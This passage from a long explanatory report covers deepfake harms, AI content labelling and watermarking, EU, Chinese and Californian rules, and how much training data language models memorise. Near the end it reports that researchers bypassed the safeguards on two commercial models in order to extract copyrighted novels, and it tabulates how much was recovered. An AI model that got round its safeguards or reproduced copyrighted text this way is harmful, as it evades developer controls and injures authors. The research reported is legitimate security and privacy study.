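The American removal duty starts only when a victim, or someone acting for them, finds the image and complains. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. This approach suits a single image posted by a former partner better than it suits the Grok case, because at the estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more within 48 hours.

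### Did Europe need new rules?

Vergnolle doubts that adding legal provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to look for this risk, and the GDPR already covered photographs of identifiable people. More than ten months after the Commission opened its case, existing law had produced no decision on Grok.

The first days of the new ban also support this view. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. One day is too short to judge a law, but such sites can operate from anywhere, so much will depend on the companies that help people find them. Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google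 and Meta how they were keeping these apps off their platforms.

However, some of the legal gaps were real. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly regulates what users share with each other or find through search. The new UK provision did not yet make it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without sharing it. In the EU, the risk-assessment duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, so they do not cover a small website that only makes fake nude images of real people.

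The objection is therefore strong for X in the EU, where a regulator already had the powers it needed, but weak for private image generation and small specialist sites. Enforcement also needs evidence from outside the companies. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went well beyond Grok and that X had blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it.

### Impersonation fraud

A fraudster needs to deceive only one person, and only until the payment is made. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Fraudsters can do the same thing more cheaply with cloned voices, and the listening tests described earlier suggest that few people would notice the voice was fake.

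The total cost is much less certain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025 and linked about $893 million of that, roughly 4 per cent, to AI. That share covers every kind of AI-related complaint, not only impersonation. It may miss victims who never learned that the voice they believed was cloned, and it may overstate deepfake fraud by including investment schemes that merely advertised an AI product. The US Federal Trade Commission put reported losses to impostor scams at $2.95 billion in 2024, but its figure does not separate scams that used synthetic voices or video.

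Neither figure measures how much fraud AI has added. Criminals impersonated relatives, officials and managers long before voice cloning, and some of the people who now lose money to a cloned voice would have lost it to an ordinary phone call. An estimate of the added harm would need to compare how often the same scam succeeds with and without synthetic media.

Advertising lets fraudsters reach far more people than phone calls do. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) reports that investigators found millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to make public figures appear to have profited from an investment. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not sufficiently assess this tactic or take effective measures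 against it. Meta can still respond, and a final decision could include a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Most of the remedies the Commission suggests do not require anyone to recognise a deepfake. They include verifying who is behind an advert, making it easier to report scams in bulk and sharing warnings with banks. These would also work against scams with no synthetic content, which is a good reason to prefer them to detection.

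### Synthetic evidence in court

Many disputes depend on a photograph of something ordinary, such as a dented car or spoiled food. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of this kind and had an AI model describe each one. Six image generators used the descriptions to produce 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The 136 lay participants correctly told genuine pictures from synthetic ones 64.8 per cent of the time overall. For pictures from the two strongest generators, their accuracy was 48.5 and 51.0 per cent, no better than chance.

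On the same task, four general-purpose AI models never called any of the 200 genuine photographs fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the hardest generator. A flag from one of these models would be fairly strong evidence that an image is fake, although the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, given the small sample. The absence of a flag would be very weak evidence that an image is genuine, and a court that treated it as proof would accept nearly all the fakes from that generator.

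People and models tended to misjudge different images, so using both should catch more fakes than using either alone. The four models mostly missed the same fakes, so adding a second model helps less than it might seem. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance records.

The experiment makes the task harder than it usually is in court, where someone normally has to vouch for a photograph and the other side can question them or ask for the original file. But to get an item admitted in US federal courts, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A witness willing to lie can meet that standard. The protection is weaker still where nobody testifies, as when a shopper sends a retailer a picture of damaged goods to get a refund. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers doing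 this with AI-altered images that the platforms could not identify.

In 2025 a California judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake video of a supposed witness. One case does not show how common forged evidence is, and any count of exposed forgeries leaves out those that went undetected.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people deny the truth. Once the public knows that anyone can fake a recording, a person caught on a genuine one can say that it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

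Suppose viewers cannot tell real recordings from synthetic ones, and 1 in 100 damaging recordings of politicians is fake. A viewer who knows only this should be 99 per cent confident a given recording is real. If the share of fakes rises to 20 in 100, that confidence should fall to 80 per cent. Every politician caught on a genuine recording benefits from the added doubt without having made a fake. Public warnings about deepfakes can have the same effect if they make people think fakes are more common than they are.

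*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether such denials work. Participants read about or watched a real politician's scandal. Some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation, either by stressing that nobody can know what is true or by blaming political opponents. When participants read about the scandal, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, and did so more than an apology or silence. When participants watched the scandal on video, the denials had little or no effect.

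The reassuring result for video comes from experiments run between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video from a written prompt. People may have trusted video because it was hard to fake. If so, its protection against denials should weaken as they learn that it no longer is. Only repeating the experiments with current audiences could settle this. The experiments also measured support immediately after a single denial, whereas in real scandals journalists can respond with witnesses or a second recording.

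In 2023, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving features might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said in public. The liar's dividend is probably larger in politics than in court, because voters can't order someone to answer under oath whether they said the words, as a judge can.

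### Elections

In January 2024, with national elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A fake audio recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote had spread in Slovakia days before its 2023 election.

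Studies of the 2024 elections mostly found much less harm than the warnings had suggested. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, identified 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan judged that half of the cases, collected worldwide, had no deceptive purpose. Some were satire, and in others a campaign had openly translated a candidate's speech. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

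These studies found no evidence that fakes changed an election result, but they could easily have missed a small effect in a close local race. Researchers can also count only the fakes that somebody recognised. The findings predate the generators whose videos people now struggle to recognise as fake, so they cannot establish what happened in the 2026 elections.

More realistic fakes may still have only modest effects. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that false political content has always been plentiful. Most people see little of it, and those who seek it out tend to agree with it already, so a more realistic fake seldom reaches someone whose mind it could change. If this argument is right, the risk is greatest in unusual conditions, such as when a recording is released too late for anyone to check or a false message misleads people about how and when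 to vote.

Persuasion by chatbots may matter more, and it does not require a fake of anyone. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk with a model that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points. These people had agreed to join a study and knew they were talking to an AI, so a real campaign would first have to get undecided or hostile voters to hold such a conversation.

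## Do labels, watermarks and provenance records work?

A mark that a generator adds while making a file can be much better evidence than anything a viewer or detector finds in the finished file. An intact mark leaves very little doubt that software made the file. Checkers learn almost nothing from a missing mark, because many generators add none and many platforms discard the marks they receive. The European Union began to require marks in August 2026, but its AI Act puts almost no duty on the platforms where most people see the content.

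### Visible labels

The simplest mark is a visible label, which is words or an icon showing that software made or altered the content. The maker can put it in the picture itself, or a platform can display it beside the post, where it is lost if someone downloads the file and shares it elsewhere. A platform learns that a post needs a label when the uploader declares it, the file carries a hidden mark, or the platform's own detector flags it. People who want to deceive won't declare it, and detectors are unreliable on content from new generators, so labelling deceptive content depends mostly on hidden marks.

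### Provenance records

A provenance record describes how someone made and edited a picture or sound. It is signed metadata, which means information stored in the file alongside the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations set up in 2021. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, says in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) that the C2PA standard is the only technology that meets the EU's criteria for signed metadata.

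When someone makes a picture with a generator that supports the standard, the generator records a few statements, such as that an AI model created the picture, the time, and the name of the tool. It then computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one pixel did. It combines the statements with the hash and signs the result with the company's secret key. A certificate attached to the signature identifies the company.

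If the user crops the picture in an editing program that also supports C2PA, the program adds a second record with a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the first record as the source, so the file carries its edit history. To verify the file, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature with the company's public key and checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If any of these checks fails, the record is no longer good evidence.

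A valid provenance record shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its statements are true. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. Records can still help against the liar's dividend described earlier, because a politician cannot easily dismiss a recording that a journalist's camera signed when it was made.

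Many platforms remove metadata from uploaded files, including any provenance record stored there. Most genuine photographs never had such a record, so a missing record is no reason to suspect that a photograph is fake.

Signed metadata can also expose the person who made a file. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that a draft of the EU's code of practice lacked privacy guidance for this metadata, although people disagree about which parts of it count as personal data. Under the final code, companies should leave out privacy-sensitive details unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

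### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. In plain text, the mark has to be in the words, because copying a paragraph copies nothing else.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplest widely known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software turns the previous token into a number and uses it to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, then converts the scores to probabilities and samples as usual.

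In the earlier example, "My sister works as a", if "teacher" and "pilot" are green and δ is 2, the probabilities of "nurse", "teacher" and "pilot" change from about 71, 26 and 3.5 per cent to 24, 67 and 9 per cent. The lists change with the preceding word, so the scheme does not favour "teacher" throughout the text. A reader sees nothing odd, but the whole passage contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

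Detection does not require the model. Anyone who knows the rule for dividing the vocabulary can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. If g of the T tokens are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens above the average for unmarked text, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. With 200 tokens and half the vocabulary green, unmarked text would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If a checker counts 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high roughly 1 time in 100,000.

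Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested watermarked 200-token passages from a small language model, with δ set to 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average. A threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4 per cent of the passages, with a theoretical false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At those rates, if 1 text in 100 were watermarked, more than 99 per cent of flagged texts would carry the watermark. The equivalent figure calculated earlier for people judging videos by eye was about 2 per cent.

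The theoretical false-positive rate assumes that each token is green or red independently of the others, which is not true of real text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an unwatermarked article about Obama could contain extra green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that the z-score test produces more false positives than the theory predicts. A university that wanted to discipline students on this evidence should first ask for the rate measured on real essays.

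Short text is harder to test. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, as in the worked example, z equals 0.3 × √T. At 800 tokens z is 8.5, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark, but at 50 tokens it is 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about 1 time in 60. Editing also weakens the signal, because the words a person adds are green only by chance.

Predictable text is hard to watermark, however long it is. If a model gives "Obama" a score of 12 and the next most likely word a score of 2, adding 2 to the lower score means the model will still almost always choose "Obama". The same applies to much computer code and to passages that a model has memorised. Many of the undetected passages in the experiment were copies, or near copies, of text written by people.

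### Google's SynthID

Google uses a family of watermarks called SynthID for text, images, audio and video. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the text version in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). The text watermark changes how the software draws the next token without changing the scores the model gives to possible tokens.

The software draws a group of candidate tokens using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It then pairs off the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one in each pair, breaking ties at random. The winners go through further rounds with new scores until one token is left, which the software adds to the text.

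In a round between two different words, each has an even chance of scoring 1, so the winner scores 1 three times in four. A word chosen without the key would score 1 half the time. A checker with the key recomputes the scores for a whole passage and looks for more 1s than chance would produce. When both candidates are the same word, as is more common in predictable text, the round adds no signal, so SynthID is also less reliable on such text.

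Unlike the green list, SynthID can preserve the probability the model gave each word, averaged over all possible keys. Dathathri, See and colleagues compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

Google's SynthID watermarks pictures by using one neural network to make tiny changes across the image and another to recognise them, even after ordinary handling such as compression. In November 2025, Google added a checker to its Gemini app so that anyone could upload a picture and ask whether it carried the mark. The company said then that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items. The checker recognises only SynthID, so a negative result does not rule out that another company's generator made the picture.

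Open-weight models are the biggest gap for every kind of watermark, because people who run them on their own computers can choose whether to mark the output. In the video experiment described earlier, an open-weight model, LTX 2.3, produced the clips that fooled viewers most often.

### How often do marks reach the viewer?

Before the European duty began, most image generators did not mark their output properly. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used systems and judged that 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and 18 per cent had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes.

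Platforms lost or ignored many existing marks. For its October 2025 audit, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*, the news outlet Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to large social networks. The platforms labelled only about 30 per cent of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content from their own generators.

The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month and reported it in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*. The video came from OpenAI's Sora with a C2PA record attached. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to open the video's description to see it.

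Performance may have improved since. YouTube now labels AI videos automatically (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). But even a provider that marks every file perfectly can achieve little if the platform neither keeps the mark nor shows it.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that software can recognise their systems' output as AI-generated, and deployers to tell people that it is.

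| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Provider of a generator | Mark output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable | Standard editing such as spell-checking; source code; very short outputs |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | Purely personal use; a lighter form of disclosure for art and satire |
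| Deployer who publishes text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Text that a person has properly reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

There are also exceptions for some law enforcement systems, and a separate duty covers software that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric data.

Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December to add marks. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a law firm summary, attributes this extension to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Nobody has to label content that they published before August.

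The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who falls under each duty. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A company is a deployer if it uses a generator to put a celebrity's likeness in an advert shown in the EU, but not if it commissions an advert and leaves its agency to decide whether to use AI. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that a deepfake needs a label even if nobody meant to deceive, so footage of a digitally de-aged actor can count as one.

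Under these guidelines, a social network that only hosts other people's deepfakes is not a deployer, and the Commission merely encourages it to preserve their marks and labels. The Digital Services Act lists clear labelling of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but this is weaker than a direct duty because it depends on the platform's own risk assessment, as the Grok case showed.

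Private individuals also fall outside the labelling duty. The Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. The generator's provider must still mark the file, but viewers will learn of the mark only if they check for it or the platform displays it.

Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source systems, but the guidelines distinguish a complete system from its components. Someone who publishes only a model's weights, without a working application, has no marking duty, though the Commission encourages them to build marking in. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product. If a private person downloads the model and runs it at home, there may be no provider with a duty to mark the output.

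### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single method generally meets all four requirements today. Companies that sign this voluntary code must therefore use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on pictures, audio and video. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text of up to 200 tokens needs none. The worked example suggests why short text is exempt, since the evidence from a watermark quickly weakens as passages get shorter.

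Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their own marks, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Signatories can restrict text checks to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because a wrong result could mislead the public. The code makes detectors for unmarked content optional, on the grounds that they are not yet good enough.

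Fact-checkers with a suspicious picture have had to upload it to each company's watermark checker separately. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their checkers work together, for instance by routing one query to the right company. This may help viewers more than a stronger watermark would, since few people will check a picture on ten websites.

By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI was not on the Commission's list of signatories. This does not put xAI in breach, because a company may comply in other ways. A company that does so must prove to national authorities that its own measures are adequate, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of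 AI-generated Content* web page.

### Enforcement so far

Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October with powers to inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines. It was the first such body that any EU country had finished setting up, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

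No fine under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December, only a few days after the duty began to cover older generators. 凤凰网 also reported that common EU technical standards for marking were still unfinished. Until these are finished, an authority can easily punish a provider that adds no mark, but will find it harder to prove that a mark is too fragile.

### China and California

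China's rules started earlier and place more of the burden on platforms. Since 1 September 2025, providers there have had to add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels to the metadata of generated files. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content as AI-generated, they tell viewers that it may be. If they detect only traces of generation, they can label the post as suspected AI content.

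This system covers the EU system's weakest point, but its "suspected" label relies on detectors, so false positives are again a problem.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in generated pictures, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text. An October 2025 amendment delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. The amendment also created duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

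| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' duties begin | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Generated text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for marks and label posts | From 2027, must look for provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |

California requires camera makers to give buyers the option of recording provenance. This is useful because more genuine pictures will carry evidence of their origin, which marks on synthetic content cannot provide, however widely they are used.

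### What labels do to belief

Labels that reach viewers change what they believe, but they also affect true content. Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, 2024). Adding an "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling it false.

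Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. If labels spread to everything made with any help from AI, readers will trust accurate reporting somewhat less for no good reason. The EU's exception for text that an editor has properly reviewed reduces this loss of trust, but it also means that readers do not learn that AI was involved.

Labelling some content can also make people trust unlabelled content more. The clearest evidence comes from *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), which tested fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels. Warnings on some false headlines made people slightly less likely to believe those headlines, but more likely to believe false headlines with no warning. The increase in belief disappeared when some true headlines were also labelled "verified", presumably because people no longer assumed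 that a headline without a warning had been checked.

When a platform labels synthetic posts, it is reasonable to trust unlabelled ones somewhat more. Suppose 20 posts in 100 are synthetic and the platform labels 30 per cent of those, the rate in Indicator's audit. It labels 6 posts, which leaves 14 synthetic ones among the other 94. Labelling has therefore lowered the chance that an unlabelled post is synthetic from 20 to about 15 per cent. But a viewer who assumes every unlabelled post is genuine will still be wrong about 1 time in 7. The danger is greatest when people see labels often enough to rely on them but platforms still miss most synthetic posts.

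People can also accept a label and still be influenced by the content. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Even participants who said they believed the warning relied on the video when judging the person's guilt.

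Labels are even less effective against persuasive arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. This may not be a failure of the label, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, but it means that a disclosure rule offers little protection against the persuasive chatbots described in the previous section.

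### Intimate deepfakes

Labelling an intimate deepfake "AI-generated" does not prevent the victim's humiliation, which does not depend on anyone believing the picture. A label might help a victim whose employer thinks the picture is real, but the picture stays online, where colleagues, relatives and strangers can still see and copy it.

Marking such a picture does not make it lawful either. The European Commission stresses that a system can comply with Article 50 and still break other rules, including the new ban on making these images. But hidden marks can give investigators some help. The code of practice encourages providers to record the names of the AI system and the company in the metadata, which could lead police or a regulator to the service whose safeguards failed.

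## How much of their training data do models memorise, and what comes out?

Language models memorise only a tiny share of their training text, but that share can include most of a famous novel. Personal data is harder to assess because many apparent leaks of email addresses and phone numbers are good guesses. The risk looks greater when a developer trains a model repeatedly on a small set of private records. Image generators also copy their training data, and one trained on head scans from 387 patients mostly produced copies of those scans.

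### Why models memorise some passages and not others

As described earlier, training lowers −log p, where p is the model's probability for the actual next token. How hard each training step pushes depends on how far the model was from the right answer. If z is the score of the actual next token, the slope of the loss is

d(−log p) / dz = p − 1

The slope is only −0.01 when p is 0.99, so the step changes almost nothing, but when p is 0.001 the slope is −0.999, close to the largest possible. Most words in an ordinary sentence are fairly easy to predict from general patterns of language, so the model learns little about that particular sentence. An unusual surname or a serial number causes a much larger change to the model, because nothing else in the data predicts it.

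One training step is seldom enough to memorise a passage, because each step changes the model's weights only slightly and later steps, on other text, can partly undo the change. A passage that recurs on hundreds of web pages shifts the weights in the same direction hundreds of times. Larger models have more weights to hold these changes, so they can retain more. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from a public collection of company emails. They recovered more from larger models, and more of the details that recurred in the training data.

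### How much can a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with data that a model can learn only by memorising it. They built sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One such token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. The amount memorised is the number of bits it takes to write down all the sequences from scratch, minus the number it takes with the help of the model's predictions:

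M = 704N − Σ (−log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives to a sequence, and the sum runs over all N sequences. As the researchers added sequences, M rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). For a model with 6.9 million parameters, M levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. That is nearly 17,000 times as much as the model could hold. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, the model could hold only 0.06 per cent of it.

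These figures are right only to an order of magnitude. The models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the Llama model, and they learned random strings instead of language. Training does not find the best possible weights, so the measured capacity is a lower bound. Storing each parameter more precisely raised the average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, while an earlier estimate by other researchers was about 2 bits. A model trained on language also uses much of its capacity for grammar and general facts. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the Llama model cannot hold most of its training text word for word.

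The first Harry Potter novel has about 80,000 words, or roughly 0.4 megabytes of text. Although 3.6 gigabytes is a tiny share of 60 terabytes, it could hold more than 8,000 novels of that length if the model stored nothing else. The capacity estimate therefore cannot rule out that a model has memorised any particular book.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text that they had carefully deduplicated. With a very small training set, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost matched the rate on passages outside the training data, so the remaining successes were probably predictable text. This result describes a typical passage that appears once, and we can infer little from it about a novel with copies all over the web.

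### Testing for extraction

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised training material. In the standard test, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data and gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The model then generates 50 more, using the most probable token at each step. The passage counts as extracted if the generated tokens exactly match the last 50 tokens of the original, called the suffix.

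Fifty tokens are about 38 English words. An exact match of that length is unlikely unless the model is close to certain of nearly every token. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 and the software samples normally, it will reproduce all 50 about once in 200 attempts. At 0.5, that would happen about once in a thousand trillion attempts.

The standard test misses some memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in an early Llama model. A user who sampled normally would get the exact rest of the passage about 14 per cent of the time, but the standard test recorded a failure because another continuation, with a few small differences, was slightly more probable. Counting this version and one other close match raised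 the probability to at least 36 per cent. In a larger test on Wikipedia, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

Other tests overestimate memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a model that was asked to repeat supplied passages did so equally well for training passages and new ones, so its success was no evidence of memorisation. The paper also examines a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. The method worked for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model may well have memorised, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

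### The matched comparison

To avoid such errors, Cooper and colleagues count output as memorised only if the model was more likely to produce it than comparable text from outside its training data. They applied this comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose developers have published its training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in that data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which came too late to be included. Each passage had a 50-token prefix.

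| Length of suffix | Training passages completed exactly | False-positive rate, from new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The researchers calculated the false-positive rate by counting the new passages that the model completed exactly, adding one to avoid understating the rate, and dividing by 5,001. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed new passages about 24 per cent as often as training passages. Testing only training passages would have made the whole 7.54 per cent look like memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only one new passage exactly, and the researchers found that its text had been in the training data.

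A finer version of the comparison uses the probability of the whole suffix in place of a yes-or-no match. The researchers rank the new passages by this probability and choose a false-positive rate α that they are willing to accept. The threshold is the Kth highest score among the N new passages, where

K = α(N + 1), rounded down

With 5,000 new passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest-scoring new passage. The memorisation rate, after subtracting the false-positive rate, was 2.64 per cent with 50-token suffixes and 1.06 per cent with 10-token ones. Long suffixes produce fewer exact matches, but they reveal more memorisation because new text rarely scores well on them.

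The method depends on how comparable the new text is to the old. Wikipedia entries from 2024 cover different events from older entries, and some repeat old sentences, which raises the threshold and makes the test more conservative. If the new entries are systematically more or less predictable than the old ones, that could bias the test in either direction.

### Whole books

There is no large sample to draw for a single book, so Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with a recent novel in the same series. They removed old quotations from the later book and used its highest-scoring remaining passage as the threshold.

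By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It had memorised almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold comes from just one other book, so the false-positive rate for these figures can't be estimated. But much of the text cleared the threshold by a wide margin. With a probability threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorised.

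Most of this text would never appear in practice. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The highest threshold was 10^−21. A passage with that probability would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word, or at least 18.7 per cent with small differences allowed. These lower figures are more relevant to the risk of leaks, while the higher figure matters more for whether the weights themselves contain a copy, which courts have begun to ask.

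Researchers ran those tests on open-weight models, where they can read every output probability. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a few opening words from each book and counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words. They first had to bypass the safeguards on two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

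| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-exact run | Cost of the extraction run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

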